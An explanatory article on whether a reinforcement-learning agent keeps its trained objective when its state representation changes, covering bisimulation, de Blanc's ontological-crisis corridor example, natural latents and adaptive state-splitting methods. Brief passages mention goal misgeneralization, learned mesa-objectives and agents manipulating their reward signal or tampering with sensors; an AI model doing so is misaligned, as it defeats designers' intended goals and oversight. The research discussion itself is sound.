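# Preserving a trained objective when an agent's state representation changes during training

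## What it means for an agent to keep its objective

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. The agent's state representation is the information it uses to make decisions, such as raw sensor readings, a coarse map, or features that a neural network has learned to extract. This representation can change during training. For example, engineers might add a camera, an algorithm might divide one region of the map into two, or the network's weights might shift so that the same scene produces different numbers inside it. Goal preservation means that the agent still pursues the same target after such a change, whether or not it is as skilled at reaching it. Average score, the usual measure, doesn't distinguish a change in target from a change in skill.

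### A hallway as a decision process

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) defines it as a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that once the current state and action are known, earlier history doesn't help predict the next state and reward.

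One of Abel's illustrations is a wide hallway with an exit at the far end. Suppose the hallway is three cells wide and five long, with row 1 at the south end and row 5 at the north. A robot can step north, south, east or west, and it stays where it is if it steps into a wall. Entering row 5, the exit, gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other step gives a reward of 0, and γ is 0.9.

A policy, π, is a rule that gives an action (or a probability for each action) in every state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so later rewards count for less. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. One step north from row 4 earns the full reward, so under the best policy the value is 1 in row 4, 0.9 in row 3, 0.81 in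 row 2 and 0.729 in row 1. The Q-values in row 3 are 0.9 for north, 0.81 for a sideways step, which wastes one move, and 0.729 for south, which wastes two.

Q-learning keeps an estimate of every Q-value. After each step, it moves the estimate for the state and action just taken toward the reward received plus the discounted best estimate at the next state. Policy-gradient training adjusts the policy's parameters directly to raise the expected return. Actor-critic methods train a policy (the actor) and a value estimate (the critic) together.

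So far we have assumed the robot knows which cell it occupies. If it has only a camera pointing at a blank wall, row 2 and row 3 may look identical. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls this perceptual aliasing. In this setting, a partially observable MDP, the agent has to keep an internal state that summarises what it has seen and done, and its policy takes that internal state as input in place of the true one.

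### Grouping states and splitting them

A state abstraction is a function φ that maps each underlying state to an abstract state, usually many to one. In the hallway, φ(column, row) = row combines fifteen cells into five groups. This loses no information about the distance to the exit, because that distance doesn't depend on the robot's column.

This grouping meets a strict condition, bisimulation. Two states may share a group only if every action gives them the same reward and the same chance of landing in each group. Written out, φ(s₁) = φ(s₂) requires that for every action a and every group G:

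R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a), and

Σ T(s′ | s₁, a) = Σ T(s′ | s₂, a), summing over all s′ in G.

*Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) gives two looser conditions. Q\*-irrelevance groups states with the same optimal Q-values, and π\*-irrelevance groups states that share an optimal action. North is the optimal action in all twelve cells below the exit, so π\*-irrelevance would merge them into one state. Q\*-irrelevance keeps the rows separate because Q-values depend on the distance to the reward, as *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains for a similar chain-shaped task.

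All three conditions refer to the reward, directly or through the optimal values. Suppose the designers now reward the agent only for entering the easternmost cell of row 5. The row grouping then fails, because a step north from row 4 earns a reward in one column but not in the others. An abstraction built for one objective can therefore leave an agent unable to represent another.

A refinement is a change after which the representation distinguishes states that it used to merge. For example, suppose that under the original reward a puddle covers the middle cell of row 3, so that any move out of it fails three times in four. The cell's value drops from 0.9 to about 0.69, and it can no longer be grouped with the other cells in its row. Row 2 then has to split as well, because a step north leads into the puddle from its middle cell but not from its side cells. Row 1 has to split because a step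 north from its cells now leads to different groups in row 2. Row 4 also has to split, because a step south can end in the puddle, even though a sensible robot would never step south from there. In the end, each of the twelve cells needs its own group.

Bisimulation is this demanding because it preserves every consequence of every action, including bad ones. Practical systems mostly use approximations. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, proposes starting with a coarse abstraction and refining it once the remaining learning error is no larger than the error due to the abstraction. The abstraction therefore changes during training by design.

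### Three kinds of change

The robot might receive a moisture sensor, which would give it information that no earlier input contained. Adding a sensor usually refines the state representation, but not always. If the robot already has a compass, a second one adds an input but doesn't let the robot distinguish any more states.

Existing states can also split without any new hardware. The robot's observations may have always included its column, but φ discarded it. When the algorithm starts to use the column, the abstract states split even though the raw observations haven't changed.

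The learned features can also change during training. In most deep networks, the encoder, which turns a state or raw observation into the features the policy uses, keeps training along with the other layers. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) connects this to the theory above by treating a network's features as a state abstraction and the remaining layers as a value estimator that uses it. When the encoder's weights change, the same cell gets a different code, even if the network still distinguishes exactly the same cells. *Imagine Beyond!* (2025) deals with agents whose encoder keeps learning as they explore, and acknowledges that the shift can make the policy unstable.

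"Representation shift" covers any change in how the same underlying state is encoded, whether or not the new encoding adds distinctions. Even pure relabelling can do harm. If the labels of rows 1 and 4 are swapped, no information is lost, but a value table that still uses the old labels gives the row farthest from the exit the value of the row next to the exit. Neural policies have a similar weakness. According to *Reward as Observation* (2026), typical deep reinforcement learning policies depend so closely on their training observations that a new observation space requires full retraining, even when the dynamics and the reward are identical.

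### Four places where the objective can sit

Whether the objective survives a change in representation depends on what "objective" means. It can mean the reward function, which a simulator or the designers' code computes outside the agent. In the hallway, that code checks whether the robot has entered row 5. It uses the robot's actual position, not its features, so no change to φ or the encoder can alter the reward function. This function normally defines the intended objective, the goal the designers trained for. Using a reward this way relies on the reward hypothesis, the idea that maximising a cumulative reward captures everything people mean by goals. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts this hypothesis among the field's implicit assumptions. But if the agent computes its own rewards by comparing its internal state with an internal goal, as in the general scheme in *Reinforcement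 Learning*, those rewards shift with the representation.

The objective can also be stored in the agent's value estimates. These are numbers attached to represented states, so they have to be reassigned when the states change. If row 3 splits into wet and dry, the two new states need initial values. Copying the old 0.9 into both overrates the puddle but keeps the robot heading north. Starting both at zero erases the preference there until new rewards rebuild it. When features shift during training, nobody chooses these values explicitly. The output layer multiplies the new features by weights fitted to the old ones, which may change the ranking of actions.

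A third possibility is that the goal is stored in the agent's own representation. Goal-conditioned policies work this way by design. They take a description of the target as an extra input, and in *Dual Goal Representations* (2025) that description is a point in a learned space. Suppose the exit's code is (0.2, 0.9), and the encoder then drifts until (0.2, 0.9) is the code for the south end. The stored numbers are the same, but they now refer to a different place. In the extreme case, nothing in the new representation corresponds to the old goal, which alignment researchers call an ontological crisis. A network may also come to hold such a goal without anyone building it in. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a goal that a trained network has learned and searches for ways to satisfy a mesa-objective.

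The last is the behavioural objective, the goal that best explains what the agent does, including in situations it was not trained on. Hubinger and colleagues define it as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, would recover. A policy's only input is the representation, so changing the representation can change the agent's choices and therefore the goal an observer would infer. Even without such a change, behaviour in training may fit more than one goal. In Hubinger and colleagues' example, every door in the training mazes is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" predict the same actions. An observer could distinguish the two goals only in an out-of-distribution maze (one unlike anything in training), where the doors are blue and other objects are red.

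A single agent's critic and policy can reflect different objectives. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a platform game whose critic gave the highest value to standing at the end wall, while its policy ran through the wall whenever it was permeable.

A stable reward function only partly protects an agent's objective. Hubinger and colleagues point out that once training stops, an agent's actions no longer depend on the objective used to train it. If training continues, the reward keeps pulling the value estimates and the policy back toward the intended target, so a good score some time later could mean either that the agent kept its objective or that it lost the objective and relearned it. Telling these apart requires a test immediately after the representation changes, before further updates.

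### Reading a drop in score

Suppose the robot has learned to reach the exit every time using its coordinates. Engineers replace the coordinates with a camera feed, and its success rate falls to zero. Two different failures could produce this score. If the robot turns in circles and bumps into walls, this is capability loss, which means the agent has become worse at reaching its target, whatever the target is. If it walks straight to the south end from every starting cell, steering around boxes, it can still navigate but its behavioural objective has changed.

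Langosco and colleagues test this distinction formally by asking whether a policy's path is more probable coming from an agent pursuing some goal or from a "device", a policy with no goal behind it. In a small gridworld, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the goal's old location was an agent, and 0.07 for a policy that had only memorised one route and got stuck. The surroundings changed in that experiment and the representation did not, but the test also applies when the representation changes, with the same limits. The calculation requires a list of possible goals with a prior probability for each, and it soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

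Another approach corrects the score for ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) scores an agent on a scale where 0 is the performance expected if the agent made no use of its capabilities and 1 is the performance expected if it used them fully. Suppose the camera is so blurred that the robot could reach the exit in at most 60% of episodes. Random wandering reaches it in 10%, and the robot reaches it in 58%. The robot's goal-directedness toward the exit is (58 − 10) / (60 − 10) = 0.96, so nearly all of the fall from 100% is capability loss. The south-walking robot would score below zero on the exit and close to 1 on the south end. The method requires a separate estimate of what the agent can do, and someone has to think of the south end as a candidate goal.

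Errors in perception can make it harder to tell whether an agent has kept its objective. If the engineers wire the camera so that north and south are reversed, the robot may go south because its internal map places the exit there. An observer would infer a new goal, but the stored goal is unchanged and the map is wrong. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) handles such cases by judging actions against the agent's internal beliefs as well as the facts. A behavioural check is also possible if the robot can update its map. If it turns round after finding no exit at the south end, a wrong map explains its path better than a new goal does.

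*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) doubts that goals can be attributed to agents objectively, because behavioural measures depend on the assumptions in their definition of a goal and internal probes depend on how one interprets the agent's internal states. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that a system simply has goal X, but a weaker one to comparing the same agent before and after a change, using the same assumptions both times.

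An agent's behaviour can change without the agent losing a skill or adopting a new goal. Starting in the middle of row 2, just south of the puddle, the robot goes north through the water while its representation contains only rows, for an expected return of about 0.62. After the refinement, it steps aside first and its expected return rises to 0.73. In the dry hallway, a robot might also switch from the east column to the west column after an update and reach the exit just as fast. Counting how often the old and new policies choose different actions would flag both robots, even though both are still heading for the exit.

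## A utility function carried from a four-cell corridor to a five-cell one

In the hallway, code outside the robot computed the reward. An agent can also have an internal utility function that assigns a number to each state in its model of the world. The agent predicts where each action leads and picks the one with the highest expected utility. If it finds that its model is wrong and replaces it, its utility function still refers to states of the old model. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology here is the agent's model of what its environment contains and how that environment behaves.

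One of de Blanc's examples is an agent that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the motion of atoms, but a quantum model may contain no atoms as such, so it is no longer obvious which states the agent should prefer. *Ontological Crisis*, by pedrochaves and TerminalAwareness, describes a human parallel in which a believer loses faith in God and has to rebuild the goals that depended on that faith.

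An agent whose utility depends only on its raw inputs avoids the crisis, because the set of possible inputs stays the same when the model changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, works this way and maximises the values it receives through a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, the reward signal is only a proxy for it, and the agent may learn to manipulate the signal.

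### Two models of one corridor

De Blanc works with finite state models, in which the environment is always in one of n hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the state changes, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends only on the current state. Two kinds of matrix describe such a model completely. Each action x has a transition matrix Tˣ, with one column per current state listing the probability of each next state. The sensor matrix A also has one column per state, listing the probability of each reading.

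The agent at first believes it is in a four-cell corridor. It can move left or right, and a move into an end wall leaves it where it is. Its sensor shows whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so its utility function U assigns the cells 0, 0, 0 and 1 from left to right. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

To give utilities to the five new cells, de Blanc builds a map φ from new states to old ones. In the hallway, φ put each state in exactly one group. Here φ is stochastic, which means that it gives each new state a probability distribution over old states. For the corridor it is a matrix with four rows and five columns. The translated utility function is the composition U∘φ:

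(U∘φ)(j) = Σ φ(i, j) U(i), summing over all old states i.

A new state that corresponds half to an old state worth 1 and half to an old state worth 0 therefore gets a utility of 0.5. Designers could write a utility function for one model they understand. Before switching the agent on, they could use the procedure to translate that function into every other model the agent might come to believe.

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, so that renaming the states makes no difference. If the models have the same structure, φ should match their states one to one, and if their structures are nearly the same, it should come close to such a match. The choice of φ does not depend on the utility function.

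### Scoring a candidate map

The search for φ also uses a second map, from old states to new ones. De Blanc writes it φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse, and looks for the pair of maps that minimises

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly a distribution Q approximates a distribution P. It equals Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when the two match and grows as Q gives less probability to things that are likely under P. For matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of the columns. (The published formula has an extra factor in each sensor term, which makes the matrix sizes incompatible. The version here follows de Blanc's description in words.)

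The product φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ, read from right to left, translates a new state into old ones, applies the old model to predict the result of action x, and translates that prediction back. D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) is small if the result is close to the new model's own prediction. D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) makes the same comparison for sensor readings, and is small if the old model, given the translated state, predicts nearly the same reading as the new model. The two terms with T₀ˣ and A₀ on the left repeat these checks in the other direction, using the new model to simulate the old one. The idea is bisimulation with sensor readings in place of rewards.

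De Blanc used hill-climbing, a search that keeps making small changes as long as they improve the total. The best of ten runs from random starting values gave this φ:

| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

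Moves and readings in the corridor are deterministic, so the divergence of a column reduces to −log q, where q is the probability that the detour gives to the correct outcome. For a step right from new cell 4, φ maps the cell to old cell 3, the old model predicts old cell 4, and φ⁻¹ maps that to new cell 5. This is correct, so the divergence is zero.

The prediction is less accurate for a step right from new cell 3. The map divides this cell about equally between old cells 2 and 3, so the old model predicts old cell 3 or old cell 4. In the published φ⁻¹, old cell 4 becomes new cell 5, and old cell 3 becomes new cell 4 with probability 0.715. The correct answer, new cell 4, therefore gets a probability of only 0.503 × 0.715 ≈ 0.36, for a penalty of −ln 0.36 ≈ 1.02. The sensor comparison adds almost nothing for this cell, because new cell 3 and old cells 2 and 3 all give the reading "neither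 end".

### A goal at the end and a goal in the middle

Each end of the corridor has its own sensor reading, so the old right end clearly corresponds to the new one. The original goal translates to U∘φ, which is 1 on new cell 5 and 0 everywhere else. De Blanc notes that this result agrees with intuition. De Blanc tries no other goal, but the published matrix is enough to translate others.

| Goal | Utilities of the 4 old cells | Utilities of the 5 new cells |
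|---|---|---|
| Right end | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Third cell | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0 |
| Either interior cell | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0.999, 1, 0 |
| The further right, the better | 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 | 0, 0.33, 0.50, 0.67, 1 |

If the goal was the third of the four cells, the translation spreads its utility across two cells. New cell 4 gets the full utility and new cell 3 gets about half, although no old cell was worth half. "Third from the left" and "second from the right" were the same cell in the old corridor but are cells 3 and 4 in the new one, and the old utility function doesn't indicate which the designers meant. The map favours cell 4 because it locates each interior cell mainly by its distance from the nearer end. If the designers chose the third cell because of a power socket three cells from the left, the translated goal ranks the wrong cell highest.

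The blur would also affect the agent's behaviour. The agent can stand still only at the ends of the corridor, so if its goal is the third cell, it has to keep stepping onto that cell and off again. In the old corridor, it has no preference between stepping off to cell 2 and stepping off to cell 4. In the new corridor, it would alternate between cells 4 and 3, because that averages about 0.75 utility per step, while alternating between cells 4 and 5 would average only 0.5. The visits to cell 3 come from uncertainty in the translation, though an observer might take them as evidence of a second goal.

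De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly restores it, which is true of the two ends but not of the middle of the new corridor. After a round trip through the old model, new cell 3 maps to itself with probability 0.276, to cell 2 with 0.360 and to cell 4 with 0.355.

The utility function is explicit, so anyone can read the translated goal without watching the agent act, and there is no risk of confusing a lost goal with a lost skill. The standard for a good translation is much less secure, because it rests on intuition about one goal in one corridor.

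De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It requires both models to have the same actions and the same possible sensor readings, which excludes a robot that gains a moisture sensor or swaps coordinates for a camera. De Blanc also leaves continuous models and time steps of different lengths for later work, and the search is intractable for large models. Even in the corridor, hill-climbing found several local optima, maps that no small change could improve, and different maps can give the agent different goals. A person can inspect a matrix of twenty numbers and reject a bad one, but could not do this for a model with millions of states.

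### Whether the old goal determines a new one

Stuart Armstrong, formerly a senior researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objects to searching for a formula at all. His example is an agent trained to make diamonds that has only encountered carbon-12, the common form of carbon. It has learned that carbon-12 in a diamond lattice is good, and that other arrangements of carbon-12 and all other elements are bad. Then it encounters carbon-13, a slightly heavier form. It could treat carbon-13 like carbon-12, which makes a carbon-13 diamond good, or like another element, which makes it bad. Both rules fit everything in its training. Armstrong concludes that there is no answer to what this agent should do, and that any method that gives one has added an assumption.

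De Blanc's criterion assumes that things which behave alike are worth the same. A carbon-13 diamond behaves almost exactly like a carbon-12 diamond, so a map that matches states by their behaviour would count it as a diamond. This assumption is often reasonable, but it would be wrong for a designer who needed crystals of a single isotope.

According to Armstrong, more context can settle whether carbon-13 is acceptable. If the agent makes diamonds for wedding rings, that purpose determines whether carbon-13 is suitable. If the agent also cares about purity, it has a reason to exclude carbon-13. The designers may also have preferences about how the agent's preferences should extend to new cases. Handling an ontology change then depends on what people want, so comparing the two models is not enough.

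Armstrong told Daniel Filan (2022), in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, that an old concept sometimes has one clear successor in the new model and sometimes several. The everyday idea of temperature has at least two, the physicist's quantity and the sensation of heat. When features that used to occur together no longer do, Armstrong wants the agent to generate several candidate rewards. In one toy example, pictures of smiling people have the word "happy" on them and the other pictures have the word "sad", until the agent gains the ability to change the text. One candidate reward would then depend on the faces and another on the words.

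If the goal were the third cell of the four-cell corridor, such an agent would keep "third from the left" and "second from the right" as separate candidates, and could ask its designers which they meant. De Blanc's map blends the two into a single utility function, which hides the choice between them. Armstrong's objection is convincing against any claim to have found the one correct translation, but weaker against using a sensible default, especially in easy cases. Armstrong's example of an easy case is a car painted a new colour, which is plainly still a car.

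### Inferring a goal from one's own past

Armstrong has also suggested that an agent could recover its goal after its model changes by applying inverse reinforcement learning to itself. It would replay its past actions and look for the utility function over the new states that best explains them. For example, a diamond maker whose model changed from something like ancient Greek science to quantum mechanics would look for a goal in quantum terms that explains the shiny crystals it had collected. Armstrong expects that the agent would at least keep behaving similarly in similar circumstances.

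The corridor's original goal is easy to recover in this way, because the agent always moved right until its sensor showed the right end and then stayed there. A goal of reaching the third cell is harder to recover. The corridor always had five cells, but the agent was counting steps on a four-cell map. From the left end it took two steps right and reached the real cell 3. From the right end it took one step left and reached the real cell 4. In the new model, the simplest explanation of this record is that the agent liked both cells, when in fact it wanted one cell and had a faulty map. To work that out, the agent has to model its own earlier mistakes, which again requires solving the translation problem of how the old map relates to the new corridor.

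Mindermann and Armstrong identify a more general obstacle in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. An observer who doesn't know how rational an agent is cannot determine what it wants from its behaviour, because a poor plan for one goal may look like a good plan for another. An agent studying itself could have an advantage over an outside observer, since it may still have a copy of the planning code that produced its past actions.

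### Concepts that survive a change of model

Armstrong's objection leaves open whether some concepts are safer to build goals on than others. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for conditions under which a concept in one model must have a counterpart in another. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions but may explain them with different latent variables, the hidden quantities a model uses to account for observations. Alice and Bob can also stand for a single agent before and after it changes its model.

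Both agents' models must give the same probabilities to a pair of observations, X₁ and X₂, which Wentworth and Lorell call agreement on observables. Each agent's latent must also satisfy mediation, which means that it explains everything the two observations have in common, so that X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent. Alice's latent is "natural" if it also satisfies redundancy, which means that either observation alone determines its value. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. Measurements of any one chunk of the gas reveal the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed states of distant chunks are approximately independent.

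Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of any mediating latent Bob uses if and only if hers is natural. If X₁ and X₂ each determine Alice's latent, then its value is part of what they have in common. Everything they have in common goes through Bob's latent, so Bob's latent determines Alice's. For the converse, Bob may use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, since both qualify as mediators. Alice's latent is a function of his in both cases only if each observation alone determines it, which is the redundancy condition.

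If Alice's utility depends only on a natural latent, it is also a function of Bob's latent. That function serves the same purpose as de Blanc's φ, without dividing any new state between two old ones.

The theorem also helps explain the pattern in the corridor. Suppose the robot has two copies of its sensor, and the four-cell and five-cell models agree on how often each reading occurs. Either copy alone shows whether the robot is at the left end, at the right end or at neither, so this distinction is a natural latent. "Right end" and "either interior cell" are goals about that distinction, and both translated cleanly. The goal "third cell" blurred, and it fails the redundancy condition because neither copy can distinguish one interior cell from another.

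The theorem is about latents, though, and *Natural Latents* doesn't prove that an agent's goals depend on natural latents. The essay *Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations* says it is useful for an agent to build its goals on representations that will keep working as it learns more. This is a reason to choose such goals, but it doesn't show that training produces them. The theorem also guarantees only that a translating function exists, so the agent would still have to find it and use it.

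Agreement on observables is hard to achieve here, because an ontological crisis often begins with a failed prediction. De Blanc's two models give different numbers of steps for crossing the corridor, so the theorem can apply only to other observations. The theorem also doesn't refute the carbon-13 argument. Suppose the old and new models match on everything the agent saw before carbon-13 appeared. The theorem then determines how to translate "diamond" in all those cases, but two translations that differ only on carbon-13 would both satisfy it.

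Natural latents do not always exist, and the interesting ones are usually approximate. Wentworth and Lorell allow for this by bounding the uncertainty that remains about Alice's latent once Bob's is known. In their worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, then does it all again. Given the coin's bias, the remaining uncertainty about the majority side is at most about 0.12 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins close to fair, for which the majority side is almost a toss-up. A small average error can therefore hide a complete failure in a few states, and a goal might depend on those states.

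A concept may satisfy only a weaker, "stochastic" kind of redundancy, in which either observation alone contains all the available information about the latent but does not determine its value. *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* (Lorell, 2026) proves that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, so does a deterministic one, with a total error at most 1,771 times as large. Later proofs reduced the factor to 96, but a stochastic error of 0.01 bits still guarantees only that the deterministic error is below 0.96 bits, nearly the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. Lorell's tests suggest that the true factor is around 2, which would lower that bound to about 0.02 bits.

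### Recomputing utility from each new model

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) has the designers describe what they want, and the agent looks for something in its learned model that matches the description. When the model changes, the agent can match the description again and recompute its utilities, without a map from old states to new ones.

In Hibbard's scheme, the agent first finds the model q that best explains its history h of actions and observations, with simpler models favoured. It then computes

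u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) U(h, z),

where z runs over the possible histories of the model's hidden states, and U is the utility function after the agent has matched the description to q. Hibbard's aim was to stop agents from tampering with their own sensors. An agent that blocks its view of the world becomes less certain about the hidden states, which makes it harder to act so that U is high.

The designers could describe the goal as "the third cell from the left". That description picks out exactly old cell 3 in the four-cell model and exactly new cell 3 in the five-cell model. It also states that the goal is defined by its position from the left, which the numbers 0, 0, 1, 0 do not record.

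The difficulty is now in the matching step. Hibbard assumes that a suitable matching algorithm exists, and accepts that the match may change as the agent keeps learning, or fail altogether. Hibbard also proves that, under some usual assumptions, an agent that can modify its utility function will not choose to do so. This proof doesn't rule out a changed match, because the agent doesn't choose that change.

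A richer representation could break the match even in Hibbard's own example. The environment has three on-off variables, and the agent observes two of them. It gets a utility of 1 whenever its action equals "the environment variable that is not observed". That description would match nothing if engineers added a sensor for the third variable, and it would match two variables if the agent discovered another hidden one. In both cases the designers still want the same thing, but the agent can no longer identify it from their description.

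## Agents that split coarse states while they learn

De Blanc's agent had to translate its utility function because nothing outside the agent supplied a new one. Reinforcement learning agents are usually better off. Code in the environment keeps paying the reward after the state representation changes, so the agent can learn new values from experience. Adaptive abstraction methods depend on this. The agent starts with a few coarse abstract states, learns for a while, splits the states that seem to combine unlike situations, and goes on learning. (An agent that stores its goal as an abstract state has a further problem, because splitting that state also divides the goal.)

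Starting with coarse states helps while data are scarce. The agent gathers a lot of experience in each abstract state, so its value estimates settle quickly, but they average over situations that may differ. *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based RL* (2015) examines how to choose between an abstraction and a refinement of it when the agent has to estimate their quality from data.

### Two situations in one abstract state

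Suppose one abstract state merges two underlying states, s1 and s2, and 30% of the agent's visits are to s1. The agent makes one choice and the episode ends. Going left pays 10 in s1 and 0 in s2. Going right pays 4 in both. The agent cannot distinguish the two states, so it learns one average value for each action:

Q(left) = 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3

Q(right) = 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 4 = 4

It therefore always goes right and earns 4. After a split, the best policy is to go left in s1 and right in s2, which earns 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8 on average. The agent's behaviour in s1 has reversed, although the reward function has not changed.

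An observer who distinguishes s1 from s2, and assumes that the agent does too, would conclude that the coarse agent prefers 4 to 10. After the split, the same observer would conclude that the agent has a new goal. The observer has to know which states the agent could distinguish at the time to infer its behavioural objective correctly.

The coarse agent can also change its behaviour without any split, because the reward attached to an abstract state is an average weighted by how often the agent's policy visits each underlying state. Going left is better on average whenever s1 makes up more than 40% of visits. If the agent changes its route elsewhere and that share rises to 45%, Q(left) becomes 4.5 and the agent starts going left in both states. Congeduti and Oliehoek (2022), in *A Cross-Field Review of State Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes*, warn that a model with fixed weights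 can be so far from the real process that its best policy is useless.

### Choosing which states to split

The agent doesn't know in advance that s1 and s2 differ, so it needs a warning sign. Dadvar, Nayyar and Srivastava (2022), in *Learning Dynamic Abstract Representations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, used disagreement among Q-values. Their method works as follows:

1. The agent starts with a single abstract state that covers the full range of every variable, such as its x and y coordinates.
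2. It runs ordinary Q-learning over its abstract states. It repeats each chosen action until it enters a new abstract state, hits an obstacle or ends the episode.
3. Every 100 episodes, the algorithm checks the recent success rate. If the rate is below 80%, the algorithm freezes the policy for 100 episodes and records the Q-values it computes for each abstract state and the action the policy takes there.
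4. The algorithm calculates the normalised standard deviation of each set of records, separates stable states from unstable ones by clustering, and splits the most unstable states up to a fixed number.
5. The agent resumes learning with the new states.

The algorithm must also choose which variable to split along. One version keeps a second table of Q-values for the underlying states and picks the variable that leaves the least disagreement among those values within each new state. A more aggressive version splits along every variable at once. The algorithm stores the splits in a tree, so how finely it divides one variable can depend on the values of the others. A taxi, for example, needs precise locations near the passenger before the pickup and near the destination afterwards.

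This method would probably miss the difference between s1 and s2. The frozen policy goes right, which yields 4 in both states, so the recorded Q-values are identical. The states differ in what going left yields, but the policy doesn't go left. The algorithm would detect the difference only if it ran the check while the agent still preferred left.

Nayyar, Shah and Srivastava (2025), in *Context-Sensitive Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning with Parameterized Actions*, extended the approach to actions with a continuous setting, such as "move left by distance d". Their algorithm, PEARL, splits the range of d as well as the states, so an agent can move precisely in a corridor and coarsely in an open room. Its splitting score for a state and action is

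H = β × SD(TD errors) + (1 − β) × SD(state values).

SD is the standard deviation. The TD error is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the current estimate. Value estimates are unreliable early in training, so β starts at 1 and the score uses only TD errors. As β falls, the score depends more on how much estimated values differ among the underlying states.

In the example, going left produces a TD error of 10 − 3 = 7 in s1 and 0 − 3 = −3 in s2. The standard deviation of these errors is √(0.3 × 49 + 0.7 × 9) ≈ 4.6. PEARL ranks states by their highest score over all actions, so it would detect the problem as long as the agent sometimes tried left.

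PEARL can also draw boundaries of any shape. It clusters the underlying states by their estimated errors and values, then trains a classifier to separate the clusters. The 2022 method could only split a variable's range into equal intervals.

Guan, Maity and Tsiotras (2026), in *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning*, added the ability to merge states again. Their actor-critic agent divides a map into squares, each of which can split into four smaller squares. The critic learns fastest, the actor more slowly, and the estimates that guide the splitting slowest of all, so the policy has nearly settled on one set of squares before the set changes. The agent keeps Q-estimates for each square and for the four squares it could become. It splits when

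max Q(child, action) − max Q(parent, action) ≥ 3(1 − γ)λ,

where the first maximum runs over all four children and all actions. The penalty λ is the price of each additional abstract state, and a split adds three of them. The agent merges four squares when the corresponding gain falls below the same threshold.

For s1 and s2, the best child value is 10 and the best parent value is 4, a gain of 6. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 10, even a four-way split needs a gain of only 3.

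| Method | Quantity measured | Score for s1 and s2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dadvar and colleagues | Spread of Q-values for the policy's own action | 0 |
| Nayyar and colleagues, early in training | Largest spread of TD errors for any action | 4.6 |
| Guan and colleagues | Best child value minus best parent value | 6 |

A high score doesn't always mean that the agent should change its behaviour. Suppose left gives no reward in either state, and right gives a reward of 10 in s1 and 4 in s2. The parent's best value is 5.8 and the best child's is 10, so the gain is 4.2 and the agent would split the state, even though right is still the best action in both halves.

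### What the new states inherit

Suppose the split copies the old values into both new states, so that each starts with 3 for left and 4 for right. The agent still goes right in both, so its behavior does not change. Going right is correct in s2, but in s1 it gets the agent 6 less per visit than going left would, and the agent can discover this only by trying left.

Each time the agent tries left in s1, the value of left moves part of the way toward 10. With a learning rate of α, the value after n tries is 10 − 7(1 − α)ⁿ. Dadvar and colleagues used α = 0.05, which takes the value past 4 on the fourth try. An agent that never explored would always go right. If the agent acts at random on 5% of its visits, and half of its random choices are left, four tries take about 160 visits to s1, or more than 500 visits to the two states together.

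Starting the new states' values at zero doesn't solve this, and it can make things worse in s1. If the agent tries right first and right's value settles at 4, the agent must then try left ten times before left's value exceeds right's.

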